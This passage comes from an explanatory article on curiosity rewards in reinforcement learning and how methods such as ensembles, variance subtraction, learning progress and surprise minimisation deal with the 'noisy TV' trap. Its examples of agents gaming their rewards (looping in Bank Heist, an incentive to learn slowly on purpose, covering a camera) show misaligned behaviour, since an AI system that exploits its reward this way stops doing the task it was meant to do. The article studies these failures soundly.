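Sekar and colleagues justify the reward as an approximation to information gain, the amount that the next observation is expected to reveal about the right model. Write φ for the features of the next image, m for the world model's internal state, w for the unknown parameters of the right model and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The gain is then

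$$\text{gain} = H(\phi_{t+1} \mid a_t, m_t) - H(\phi_{t+1} \mid a_t, m_t, w)$$

The first entropy term is the total uncertainty about the next image. The second is the uncertainty due to noise, which would remain even if the agent knew w. Plan2Explore assumes the same fixed noise level everywhere, so the second term is constant and the reward varies only with the spread of the predictions.

After exploring without a task, Plan2Explore receives a reward function and trains a task policy inside its world model. On 20 simulated control tasks, such as walking and flipping, it performed nearly as well as Dreamer, an agent that had the task reward throughout training. These simulations contain little randomness, so the results are evidence that Plan2Explore explores well, but not that it resists noise.

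The argument that models converge on the average holds only if they are trained on the same situation many times. This condition fails if a television fills the current view as well as the next one. Each model must then predict from an input that is new to it, and the models may extrapolate differently. Ensembles can also fail in the opposite direction. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) notes that the models often converge too early on the same outputs, which would remove the reward from places the agent has yet to explore.

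### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, use a single network with two outputs for each of the D values in an observation. One output is the predicted mean $\hat{\mu}_j$, and the other is the predicted variance $\hat{\sigma}_j^2$. The network trains to reduce the loss

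$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{j=1}^{D} \left[ \frac{(o_{t+1,j} - \hat{\mu}_j)^2}{\hat{\sigma}_j^2} + \lambda \log \hat{\sigma}_j^2 \right]$$

and the agent, which they call an aleatoric mapping agent, receives the error minus the predicted variance:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{j=1}^{D} \left[ (o_{t+1,j} - \hat{\mu}_j)^2 - \eta \, \hat{\sigma}_j^2 \right]$$

Predicting a higher variance reduces how much a large error adds to the loss, but it also increases the logarithm term. If the average squared error for a pixel is E, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance is E/λ. At that variance, with λ and η both equal to 1, the average reward for pure noise is zero.

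However, E is the entire current error, including the part that more training would remove. If the variance output adapts faster than the mean, the agent loses its reward for things it could still learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation between learnable error and noise. They add that variance estimates are unreliable far from the training data, which is where an exploring agent tends to go.

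In the original test with pairs of digits, the rewards for random and predictable pairs eventually became equal. When Hou and colleagues repeated the test, this took about 400 training steps. Until then, the two kinds of pair earned different rewards, so an agent could still favour the random ones.

The main test used MiniGrid worlds with four or six rooms. The researchers made an otherwise useless action replace about half of the next observation with random numbers, and counted the different states each agent visited over five runs. Without the noise, agents using either ordinary prediction error or the corrected reward visited more states than agents with no curiosity. With the noise, the agent using ordinary prediction error explored far less, and random network distillation also did badly. The noise barely affected the aleatoric mapping agent or an agent rewarded for ensemble disagreement.

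These results depended on λ, as a smaller comparison with an early version of the code shows:

| η | λ | States visited, no noise | States visited, action-triggered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 115 | 107 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 70 |
| 1 | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 | 3 |

In theory λ = 1 is correct, but in practice it let noise trap the agent again. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that MiniGrid's sparse observations made the network slow to predict variance, so they chose λ = 0.1. With this setting, the network overstates the noise tenfold at its optimum, so they clipped the reward to between 0 and 1 to keep it from going negative. A designer who tuned λ without a source of noise would have little reason to reject λ = 1, because its result of 85 states looks respectable.

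Ensembles handled noise less well in video games. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, an extra action replaced the game image with random small photographs, and curiosity was the agents' only reward. The noise trapped agents that used random network distillation, ensemble disagreement, inverse-dynamics features or plain pixel error, while the aleatoric mapping agent kept exploring. Random pixels hurt the ensemble agent in *Mario* much more than photographs did. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that ensembles and random network distillation fail when the source of noise can produce many new images. Without the extra action, though, random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features both beat the aleatoric mapping agent, which predicted raw pixels.

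### A trap that came with the game

The researchers also found an unintended trap in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to stop the police. Whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity learned to drive in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither where the banks would appear nor when the dynamite would explode.

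In the earlier version of their work, Mavor-Parker and colleagues report that the game score rose as the agent fell into the trap, because banks sometimes reappeared directly on top of the car. They had noticed the trap in gameplay videos from the original work on inverse-dynamics curiosity. To measure its effect on exploration, they counted the maze pixels the car crossed, and the count dropped sharply as the score rose. When they subtracted predicted variance from the same curiosity reward, the car covered more of the maze but scored less.

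An aleatoric mapping agent working on pixels played differently. It robbed no banks, so the police did not chase it and it could drive around for a very long time. Two of its five runs covered the maze well and two covered it extremely well, but in the fifth the agent stopped exploring.

### What one random screen earns under each reward

The screen from the earlier example, whose brightness is 0 or 20 with equal chance, has a mean of 10 and a variance of 100. With an initial prediction of 0, raw prediction error gives an average reward of 200 at first and 100 after long training. The other rewards need a few more assumptions:

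- **Random network distillation:** suppose that the fixed network outputs 4 for the dark image and 12 for the bright one, and the learning network outputs 0 at first. The average reward is then (16 + 144)/2, or 80. There are only two images to learn, so it falls to zero.
- **Disagreement:** suppose that five models begin by predicting 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. Their variance is 62.5. After n looks at the screen, each model predicts the average of its own sample, and the expected variance is about 100/n.
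- **Aleatoric mapping:** suppose that the network first predicts a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with λ = η = 1. The average reward starts at 199. After training, the error and the predicted variance are both 100, so nothing is left.

| Reward | First look | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 200 | 100 |
| Random network distillation, two images | 80 | 0 |
| Random network distillation, images that never repeat | 80 | up to 16 |
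| Disagreement of five models | 62.5 | 1 after 100 looks, 0.01 after 10,000 |
| Aleatoric mapping, λ = 1, η = 1 | 199 | 0 |
| Aleatoric mapping, λ = 10, η = 1 | 199 | 90 |
| Aleatoric mapping, λ = 1, η = 2 | 198 | −100 |

The rewards are on different scales, so only the change along each row matters. The third row replaces the single brightness with a large panel of random pixels. If the fixed network still outputs 4 or 12 equally often, and the learning network learns only their average, 8, its squared error stays at 16. The reward will be lower to the extent that the learning network generalises from one frame of static to the next.

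The last two rows show the effects of an aleatoric mapping agent's settings. With λ = 10, the network predicts a variance of only 10, and the screen still traps the agent. With η = 2, the setting used for the video games, the agent loses reward for watching noise, which should drive it away. The same penalty would also discourage it from crossing a noisy area to reach something useful.

All of these rewards are high when an agent first observes something, so the agent will spend some time at any new source of noise. On a robot, this may waste valuable time.

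### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues propose a method in which the agent infers after each step what the chance element must have been, then checks whether its model accounts for everything else. This avoids estimating how much noise there is. Their example is a bet on a hidden die roll. Someone who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five. Given that, the loss does not surprise anyone who knows the rules. Someone who did not know the rules could not have made the inference, and would still have something to learn from another bet.

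In the algorithm, a network called the generator receives the observation, the action and the next observation, and outputs a list of numbers z. A second network, g, reconstructs the next observation from the current one, the action and z. The reward has two parts, with a weight κ:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{\kappa} \lVert o_{t+1} - g(o_t, a_t, z_{t+1}) \rVert^2 + \log \frac{p(z_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)}{p(z_{t+1})}$$

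The first part is the error that remains once z is known. On its own it would be useless, because the generator could copy the next observation into z, making the error zero everywhere, and the agent would never be curious. The second part prevents this. It is zero on average only if z is independent of the current observation and action, so z can carry what was unpredictable but nothing the agent could have worked out beforehand. For the random screen, z needs to record only whether the brightness was 0 or 20. In a predictable corridor, z should carry nothing, and the agent has to learn the corridor to eliminate the error.

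The program can't calculate the second part exactly, so a third network, the critic, estimates it by trying to tell the real z for a step from z values from other steps. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the ideal reward falls to zero once the networks reach their best settings, if the networks are flexible enough to represent the world. They also prove that, for a small enough κ, this reward never falls below a standard measure of the difference between the world and the agent's model. But with a weak critic, z could carry predictable information without a penalty, and the agent would stop seeking out places it had not learned.

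They added this method to BYOL-Explore, an earlier curiosity agent that predicts learned features of future observations. The first test was a maze in which the agent saw only the 5 by 5 grid of squares around it. Four markers recorded how far it got, and its only reward was curiosity. Each result comes from three runs.

| Noise in the maze | BYOL-Explore | Random network distillation | With hindsight |
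|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches all four markers | Reaches all four, then loses interest | Reaches all four |
| Blocks that move at random | Gets little further than the second marker | Explores the whole maze | Explores the whole maze |
| Static on a random quarter of frames | Does worse than with moving blocks | Does worse than with moving blocks | Explores as well as before, after a slightly longer start |
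| Static whenever the agent chooses to do nothing | Falls into the trap at once | Does much worse | Explores as well as without noise |

Random network distillation works with the moving blocks, probably because they have only a limited number of positions. It works poorly with static, especially when the agent can produce the static on demand. Static that appears at random leaves three quarters of the frames clean, but an agent that can produce it at any time may see hardly any clean frames.

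Results from Atari games are similar. With sticky actions in *Montezuma's Revenge*, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress on curiosity alone, whereas the version with hindsight found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. Hindsight also helped in most of the ten hardest exploration games, although each figure comes from a single run. In *Bank Heist*, the version with hindsight scored far higher than BYOL-Explore. However, Jarrett and colleagues used the game score to measure exploration, and a trapped agent can raise its score in that game, so the number of rooms found in *Montezuma's Revenge* is better evidence.

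### Keeping only what the agent controls

Another family of remedies ignores whatever does not depend on the agent's actions. Inverse-dynamics features, for example, can leave out leaves moving in the wind, but they tend to keep static that the agent itself has switched on.

In principle, the features could leave out the pattern of pixels in the static, because the presence of the static is enough to identify the action. An ideal encoder would keep only the fact that the static is on, and the forward model would soon learn to predict it. But the training only requires the features to contain enough information to guess the action. It doesn't require them to leave out anything else, so the unpredictable pattern can stay in the features and keep the prediction error high. The endless driving in *Bank Heist* is an example of the same failure in a game.

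Xu and Triesch (2025), in *From Kicking to Causality*, measure control directly. Their reward, the Causal Action Influence Score, compares two distributions of what the agent sees next: the distribution after a particular action, p(h | a), and the distribution over everything the agent does, p(h). The distance between them is the least total movement of probability that would turn one into the other. For a single number, with $q_a$ and q as the quantile functions of the two distributions, it equals

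$$W = \int_0^1 \left| q_a(\tau) - q(\tau) \right| d\tau$$

The program learns 49 quantiles of each distribution and averages the gaps between them.

The test imitates a classic experiment on infants. A simulated baby lies in a crib under a hanging mobile, and an invisible rope ties one of its limbs to the mobile for part of the session. Every 0.6 seconds, the agent decides whether to move each of 12 joints. The session has 500 steps without the rope, 1,500 with it and 500 after its removal. In a noisy version, a random force of 40 newtons shakes the mobile throughout.

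When nothing else moved the mobile, three rewards taught the baby to kick with the right limb: the distance the mobile travelled, the amount of change in the baby's visual features, and the causal score. When the random force was on, only the causal score worked. The distance travelled came straight from the simulator, so better sensors would not have helped. That distance included movement caused by the random force, which masked the effect of the kick.

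The causal score works here because the shaking is present in both distributions and largely cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the agent causes it. Suppose that a screen stays at brightness 10 unless the agent presses a button, which turns it to 0 or 20 with equal chance. If the agent presses on a fraction q of steps, each press earns 10(1 − q) and each step without a press earns 10q. The average is

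$$q \cdot 10(1-q) + (1-q) \cdot 10q = 20q(1-q)$$

which peaks at 5 per step when the agent presses half the time. More training does not reduce it, because the agent really does influence the screen. A button that always turned the screen to 20 would earn exactly the same. The score measures how much an action matters to what the agent sees, and it can't distinguish an effect worth learning from a random one of the same size.

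Xu and Triesch did not test noise that the baby could trigger. The baby's head and torso were fixed, so it could not change its view by turning away. Each joint had only two options. A robot with a movable camera would have far more ways to influence what it sees.

### Which remedies are still in use

Random network distillation remains a standard method for comparison in 2026, partly because it is simple. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested it on three exploration tasks without a task reward. It did better than an agent without a bonus on two tasks but failed on the third, a spiral maze. An agent rewarded for uncertainty in a learned model of its environment did better than the agent without a bonus on all three. Their new method matched or beat both exploration methods. It still uses the idea behind random network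 distillation, training one network to cancel a fixed random network and treating the remainder as a sign of novelty. The agents received positions and speeds rather than camera images, so the results provide little evidence about how these methods handle static.

Some researchers now use the same error without making it a reward. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a robot policy that turns images and instructions into movements. It applies random network distillation to 720 numbers from inside the policy, and the resulting error helps set how much random variation the program adds to the robot's actions. The robot gets no reward for novelty, so it has no direct incentive to look for noise.

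Disagreement is common in agents that learn a world model, where a few small extra networks add little computation. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses it to train a driving agent before giving it a task, and includes random network distillation and inverse-dynamics curiosity for comparison. *Learning to See through Action* lists Plan2Explore among the main ways to explore with a world model. The agent in *Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) imagines several action sequences from the same starting point and measures how widely their predicted returns differ, without using an ensemble. To judge whether this spread is large, it also imagines its preferred sequence several times and measures how much the return varies. The agent matched or beat the strongest competing method on 15 of 18 control tasks.

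## Rewarding what the agent's model learns instead of its errors

Random network distillation, ensembles and variance subtraction try to remove noise from a reward for error or novelty. An older approach rewards learning progress, which is how much new data reduces the model's error. Static should then stop attracting the agent, because watching it never improves the model. In practice, the results depend heavily on how the program measures the improvement.

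### From error to the fall in error

The idea goes back to two papers by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In one, *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), he rewarded an agent whenever its forward model wrongly predicted what happened. The agent looks for events it predicts badly. As the model learns to predict them, the reward fades and the agent moves on.

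Later that year, Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) described what researchers now call the noisy TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for its model's errors never stops earning reward from random events. Schmidhuber also wanted an agent that would master easy things before hard ones, which a reward for error does not encourage.

His remedy uses a second network, C, which learns to predict how large the model's error will be. After each step, the program updates both networks and rewards the agent for the fall in C's output:

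$$r_t = C_t(o_t, a_t) - C_{t+1}(o_t, a_t)$$

If the expected error rises, the reward is negative. In an artificial world with 100 states and both random and predictable events, the model's error on the predictable events fell up to ten times faster than with random search.

In theory, noise should earn nothing under such a reward. Suppose that an update moves the model's prediction of a random number from c to c′. The expected improvement on a new sample is

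$$\left[\sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2\right] - \left[\sigma^2 + (\mu - c')^2\right] = (\mu - c)^2 - (\mu - c')^2$$

The irreducible noise σ² cancels. Once the prediction has settled at the mean μ, there is no improvement left to reward.

### How noise can still earn a reward

This cancellation holds for averages over new samples. A program that measures progress after every step usually has only one sample, and the simplest method uses it both before and after the model trains on it.

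The earlier screen has a brightness of 0 or 20 with equal chance, so the best prediction is 10. Suppose a model predicts 10, and each update moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest picture. If the screen shows 20, the prediction moves to 11 and the squared error on that picture falls from 100 to 81. The agent's reward is the difference, 19, and it would have been the same for a dark picture. But the update has made the model slightly worse, because its expected squared error on the next picture has risen from 100 to 101.

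In this simple model, the reward is 19% of the squared error whatever the agent is looking at, so the progress reward ranks the screen and everything else exactly as raw prediction error does. In a large network the percentage varies, because one update also changes the network's other predictions. But training on a picture will still usually reduce the error on that picture, whether or not it contains anything to learn.

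A better measurement compares the errors on two successive pictures. If the prediction is 11, the squared error is 121 for a dark picture and 81 for a bright one, so the difference between successive errors is 40, 0 or −40. These differences average zero, as the theory requires, but only if the program keeps the negative values.

| How the program measures progress | Average reward per look at the screen |
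|---|---|
| Same picture, before and after training on it | 19 |
| Two successive pictures, negative values kept | 0 |
| Two successive pictures, negative values set to zero | 10 |
| Two successive pictures, absolute value | 20 |

The last row matters because Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that the signed formula may be suboptimal. An absolute value would usefully send an agent back to material its model is forgetting, but without careful averaging it would also reward every fluctuation caused by noise.

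### Predicting the earlier error

Learning Progress Monitoring, the method that Hou and colleagues propose, avoids testing the model on a picture it has just trained on. It has two networks: a forward model, and an error model g that predicts how wrong the previous version of the forward model would have been. The method works in four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the program calculates the logarithm of the forward model's mean squared error on the new observation.
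2. It stores this value in a queue of fixed length, together with the old observation and the action.
3. The reward is the error that g predicted minus the error that occurred.
4. After every N steps, the program trains the forward model on the stored observations and the error model on the stored errors.

With $f_\tau$ as the forward model after its latest update, τ, and D as the number of values in an observation, the reward is

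$$r_t = g_\tau(o_t, a_t) - \log\left( \frac{1}{D} \lVert o_{t+1} - f_\tau(o_t, a_t) \rVert^2 \right)$$

The error model gives an average, whereas a direct comparison would use one noisy value. Hou and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version, the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing and is otherwise at least proportional to the information gained. Without the averaging, the reward can be negative even when the model is learning. The proof assumes that the noise has the same normal distribution everywhere, which is not true of a room with one television in it.

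Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the proportional fall in error. A fall in squared error from 900 to 810 earns about 0.105, and so does a fall from 9 to 8.1. An agent in a predictable corridor therefore keeps earning reward while the error is falling steadily, even if the improvements become too small to matter.

In the test with pairs of handwritten digits, the rewards for random and predictable pairs were similar from the start, and both reached zero after about 150 training steps. Variance subtraction took about 400 steps. The other experiments compared the method with six alternatives, including ensemble disagreement, random network distillation and inverse-dynamics curiosity.

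In the 3D maze, which has 2,176 places to visit, the agent using Learning Progress Monitoring visited an average of 1,434 with the flickering wall and 1,340 with the random photographs, more than with any other method. Without noise, the method that counts steps between views did best, with 1,276. Learning Progress Monitoring averaged 1,348 over the three versions, 95 more than the next-best method. Its agent visited more places with the flickering wall than without it. Resistance to noise can't explain that, so some of these differences may be due to chance or the layout.

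The drawback of this resistance is clearer in *MountainCar*. Without noise, the agent covered 76.5% of the bins, ranking fifth of seven and well behind ensemble disagreement at 91.2%. When an action could trigger noise, the agent ranked first with 67.0%, while ensemble disagreement fell to 61.0%. That lead is weak evidence because there were only five runs, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points, but the agent's smaller drop in coverage is more convincing.

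Hou and colleagues also tested Atari games with and without noise. In the noisy versions, two extra idle actions replaced the picture with a random photograph. Their agent did best in four of six comparisons. Its score in *Space Invaders* fell by 3.9% with noise, whereas the agent that had done best without noise lost its entire score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agent reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, and the alternatives needed at least 40 million to match it.

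### Subtracting the error that will remain

*Curiosity-Critic* starts from a different objection, that progress on the latest step ignores what the update does to everything the model learned before. Its ideal reward adds up the improvement over the agent's whole history. If $e_i(\theta_t)$ is the error on experience i of the model as it stands at step t, the reward is

$$r_t^{\text{ideal}} = \sum_{i \le t} \left[ e_i(\theta_t) - e_i(\theta_{t+1}) \right]$$

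To calculate this, the program would have to rerun the model on every past experience after each update. But most of the terms cancel in the undiscounted sum of rewards over a whole run. Suppose the error on one experience is 10 at the visit and then falls to 7, 4 and finally 3. Its contributions to the sum are (10 − 7) + (7 − 4) + (4 − 3), or 7, which is the first error minus the last. The program can therefore reward each step with the current error minus the error that will remain when training ends.

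Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a small network φ, the critic, estimates it:

$$r_t = e_t(\theta_t) - \phi_{t+1}(s_t, a_t)$$

At each step, the program measures the model's error, updates the model and measures the error again on the same observation. It trains the critic to predict this second error, and the reward is the first error minus the critic's prediction. If the critic always output zero, the method would become Schmidhuber's reward for error. Subtracting the second error itself, without a critic, would give one-step progress.

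The critic's training target is the error after the latest update, which may be far from the final error. A critic that tracked this target perfectly would give the same average reward as one-step progress. The actual critic's advantage must therefore come from averaging over many visits, sharing what it learns between similar places, and lagging behind the model's improvement. In this respect it resembles the second network in Schmidhuber's design.

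The test used the 30 by 30 grid with one predictable half and one random half. Each cell shows 200 black or white pixels, which the model must predict from the cell's position. The table gives the model's average error on the 450 predictable cells after 35,000 steps, over five runs, and how much time the agent spent in those cells late in training.

| Reward | Final error | Late steps in the predictable half |
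|---|---|---|
| Current error minus the true noise level | 1.736 | 95.3% |
| Critic, neural network | 1.858 | 70.9% |
| Critic, separate average for each cell | 1.912 | 32.0% |
| Random network distillation on coordinates | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| None (random movement) | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| One-step progress | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| Visit count | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation on pictures | 6.842 | 1.3% |
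| Raw prediction error | 7.114 | 0% |

One-step progress did much better than raw prediction error but worse than random movement. The paper's explanation is that a single update can sharply reduce the error on any cell, including a random one, as in the screen example. This result needs some caution because the grid has no walls and the agent starts at the border between the halves, which makes random movement work unusually well. The individual runs of the two methods also overlap. The result doesn't count against Schmidhuber's original method, which used a learned average instead of a single before-and-after comparison.

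Time spent in the predictable half explains only part of the ranking. The agent rewarded by visit counts spent more time there than the random agent did, yet ended with more than twice the error. *Curiosity-Critic* attributes this to visits wasted on random cells, but that explanation doesn't fit those figures. The order in which the agent visited the predictable cells, or how evenly it covered them, may matter as much as the time it spent there.

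The neural critic's estimate came within 5% of the true noise level after only 400 steps. If the estimate for a noisy cell is too low, the agent returns to the cell, and each visit helps correct the estimate. If the estimate is too high, the agent has no reason to return, although random actions, which made up 30% of the total, would occasionally bring it back.

The noise in this grid is also easy to subtract. Every pixel is 0 or 1 and the best prediction is 0.5, so the error is 7.07 for every random picture. With most noise, the error varies more. Suppose a screen shows brightness 0 three times out of four and 40 otherwise. The best prediction is 10, so the error is 10 or 30, with an average of 15. A perfect critic subtracts 15, which leaves a reward of −5 or 15, with an average of zero. But the program in these experiments set negative rewards to zero, which would raise the average to 3.75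 per look, however long the training lasted.

### Valuing a whole imagined sequence

The two preceding methods score a step after the agent has taken it. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much a planned sequence of steps would teach the model. Its reward, Conditional Information Gain, bases this estimate on disagreement within an ensemble.

Conditional Information Gain builds on Plan2Explore, which scores each imagined step separately. If an imagined sequence of 15 steps keeps returning to the same unfamiliar junction in a maze, Plan2Explore gives full reward every time, even though the first visit would provide most of the information. Conditional Information Gain subtracts the information that earlier steps cover.

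For each imagined step t, let $\delta_k^{(t)}$ be the difference between model k's prediction and the average prediction of all M models. The program compares every pair of steps j and t:

$$K_{jt} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \delta_k^{(j)} \cdot \delta_k^{(t)}$$

$K_{tt}$ is the total disagreement at step t, the quantity that Plan2Explore rewards. $K_{jt}$ is large when the models disagree in the same way at both steps, which suggests that one observation would settle both questions. The reward is then

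$$r_t = \log\left( K_{tt} + n - \mathbf{k}^\top (K_{<t} + n I)^{-1} \mathbf{k} \right)$$

Here $K_{<t}$ holds the comparisons among the earlier steps, **k** holds the comparisons between those steps and step t, and I is the identity matrix. The noise term n is the average squared error of the models' mean prediction.

Suppose that n is 1 and the disagreement is 9 at each of two steps. The first step earns log 10, or 2.30. The second step also earns 2.30 if the models disagree there in an unrelated way. If they disagree in exactly the same way, the program subtracts 9²/10 from the second disagreement, which leaves 0.9, and the step earns log 1.9, or 0.64.

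Joseph and colleagues compared the method with six others on twelve tasks, with five runs of each. The agents received no task reward. In MiniGrid, the score was the number of episodes in which an agent happened to solve the task. In the robot simulations, it was the share of places, arrangements of objects or subtasks that the agent reached. All the methods used the same kind of world model. Plan2Explore also used the same five-member ensemble as the new method, so comparing these two isolates the effect of the reward.

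In a chain of seven rooms, Conditional Information Gain solved the task about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. It also led by a wide margin when a robot arm had to rearrange three cubes. But in a maze with blocked and locked doors, APT, which seeks a wide spread of states, succeeded about twice as often as Conditional Information Gain, and in a simple tabletop scene two other methods reached full coverage sooner. Across all twelve tasks, Conditional Information Gain had the highest aggregate score, and its estimated chance of beating any given alternative on a randomly chosen task was above 79%.

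### Distractors that the agent can refresh

Five of the twelve tasks contained a distractor that the agent could change at any time but could not predict. In two MiniGrid tasks, the "drop" action gave the visible floor new random colours. In the chain of rooms, the same action recoloured an orb instead, because the green goal had to stay recognisable. A four-legged robot in a maze could change the wall colours by raising one of its action values above a threshold. In a puzzle with nine buttons, pressing the centre button changed the robot arm's appearance.

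An agent loses nothing by ignoring the MiniGrid distractors, because dropping things is useless in these tasks. The button puzzle is harder because the centre button is also part of the puzzle, so the agent can't just learn to avoid it.

On all three MiniGrid tasks, only Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore kept succeeding at a meaningful rate. The other methods, including random network distillation and inverse-dynamics curiosity, dropped to almost no success. So did APT, which had been the best method in the maze with locked doors. In the four-legged robot's maze, Conditional Information Gain kept nearly all its coverage while Plan2Explore lost some. In the puzzle, the best method multiplied Plan2Explore's reward by an elliptical bonus. It did better with the distractor than without it, and Joseph and colleagues say they have no clear explanation.

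Their claim that the two ensemble methods are immune to the distractor by construction is too strong, since random photographs trapped agents rewarded for ensemble disagreement in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' video-game experiments. The models can probably average over new floor colours more easily than over a new photograph that fills the view, because the colours leave the shapes in the image unchanged.

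### What these rewards cost

**Extra computation** is the best-documented drawback. Conditional Information Gain needs less than 1% more arithmetic than Plan2Explore, but took about 10% more time in practice. The computation needed to compare steps grows with the cube of the sequence length, so the method suits 15 imagined steps better than an episode of several hundred. Hou and colleagues argue that their two networks need about as much computation as variance subtraction and much less than an ensemble.

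Learning Progress Monitoring delays its reward. It gives none until its queue is full, and the forward model improves only at scheduled updates. An agent that glances into a new room and leaves gets no credit for what the model later learns from the glance. The agent may even be penalized for the first look if the error model has seen only familiar rooms and predicts too small an error. This is an inference from the formula, though in *Montezuma's Revenge* the reward rose sharply when the agent reached a new area. The grid experiment measured the effect of a slow estimate. The model took 25,300 steps to bring its error below 3 with a separate average for each cell, compared with 13,400 with the neural critic.

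**Forgetting.** A network that trains on new material can get worse at the old material, which then looks learnable again. *Curiosity-Critic* argues that rewards based only on the latest step allow this, but its experiments do not measure forgetting separately. Its ideal reward does not fully solve the problem either. For example, suppose a model can remember only one of two rooms, so each visit lowers the error for that room from 900 to 0 and raises the other's from 0 to 900. An agent that walks back and forth gets 900 per visit from one-step progress. The ideal reward, which sums over the whole history, alternates between 900 and 0, so the agent still averages 450 per visit even though its model never knows both rooms. Learning Progress Monitoring would give no reward for this particular cycle, because the error on each return is as high as its error model predicts.

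**An incentive to learn slowly.** An agent might also gain by keeping its model poor and improving it later. In the earlier corridor example, the squared error starts at 900 and falls by a tenth with each visit. Without forgetting, the rewards for progress total 900 however fast the model learns. If the reward is instead the current error minus the final error, the total is 900/0.1, or 9,000, and it rises to 18,000 if the model learns half as fast. In practice, a critic that follows the current error closely would remove most of this incentive, but it would also make the reward more like one-step progress. The agents in these experiments could affect their models only by choosing what to observe, and none of the papers reports an agent that deliberately slowed its own learning, so the danger is still theoretical.

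### Whether people follow learning progress

Hou and colleagues were inspired by *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), in which 382 people guessed what cartoon monsters liked to eat. On each of 250 turns, each person could choose any of four families of monsters. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth family's tastes were random.

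A model of people's choices that included both their recent success rate and their recent progress fitted better than a model with only one of the two. It fitted best for over 70% of participants. Among people whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those mainly drawn to whatever they got wrong.

Poli, Meyer and colleagues found similar results in two further experiments. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, adults stayed longer with a source of information while they were making more progress. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), 102 four-year-olds also showed a preference for progress. Novelty attracted people in both experiments too.

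People are also susceptible to noise. When Ten and colleagues told one group to learn as much as possible for a test, the group spent 37% of its turns on the random family, compared with the 25% expected from an even split. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they asked people to learn about all four families. The group without a learning goal spent 23% of its turns there.

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with something closer to a noisy TV. Its 57 participants moved through a network of 61 images in search of a cash prize, and one action led into a region of 50 images that followed each other at random. Participants knew that there were prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Those who had found only the 2-franc prize kept exploring the random region, and their searches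 did not get shorter over the next four rounds. Some participants kept exploring it even after finding the 4-franc prize, the largest available.

Poor knowledge of the layout doesn't obviously explain this, since 30 of the 57 participants could afterwards draw the whole path to the prize correctly. The participants behaved more like simulated agents that seek novelty than like those that seek information gain, which eventually lose interest in such a region.

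## Rewarding a predictable view, and why the agent may then avoid seeing

Rewarding an agent for surprise can leave it watching static. A designer can prevent this by reversing the sign of the reward, so that the agent is rewarded for observations it finds predictable. But the agent may then cover its camera lens, since that is often the easiest way to make the images predictable.

### Reward for familiar observations

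The best-known method of this kind comes from Berseth, Geng and colleagues. In *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", the reward is the log-probability of the current observation:

$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(o_t)$$

Here p is a density model fitted to the current episode's observations so far, and $\theta_{t-1}$ denotes its parameters before the update on the new observation. Suppose a square on a game board was empty in nine of the last ten observations, and the model gives "empty" a probability of 0.9. An empty square then contributes −0.11 to the reward, and a filled one −2.30.

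The model starts over in each episode and changes at every step, so the same board can earn different rewards at different times. The policy therefore receives the model's current parameters and the step number along with the observation. With these, it can take a few surprising steps to reach a place that will soon become familiar.

The reward produces useful behaviour in worlds that Berseth and colleagues call unstable, where disruptive things happen whatever the agent does. In *Tetris*, for example, blocks keep falling and fill an idle player's board, so the agent must clear rows to keep the board familiar. After 3,000 epochs of training on this reward alone, the agent played without dying, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for dying. Agents trained on inverse-dynamics curiosity or random network distillation built ever more varied piles of blocks, and their play got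 worse. These results are averages over six runs.

Simulated humanoids also learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit them, whereas novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off.

In a static world, the agent can earn the same reward by doing nothing. To distinguish static from unstable worlds, Berseth and colleagues measure how much more varied an agent's states are than a random agent's. They add the result for a novelty-seeking agent to the result for a surprise-minimising one. For *Tetris* the sum is 1.5 − 11.9, or −10.4, which marks an unstable world. For the Atari game *Berzerk* it is 17.2 − 2.9, or 14.3, so they expect the method to do poorly there. The arm and basket from the earlier examples would also count as static, since the block stays put until the arm moves it. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement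 Learning* (2024), the agent learns which sign of the reward suits its world.

### The dark room

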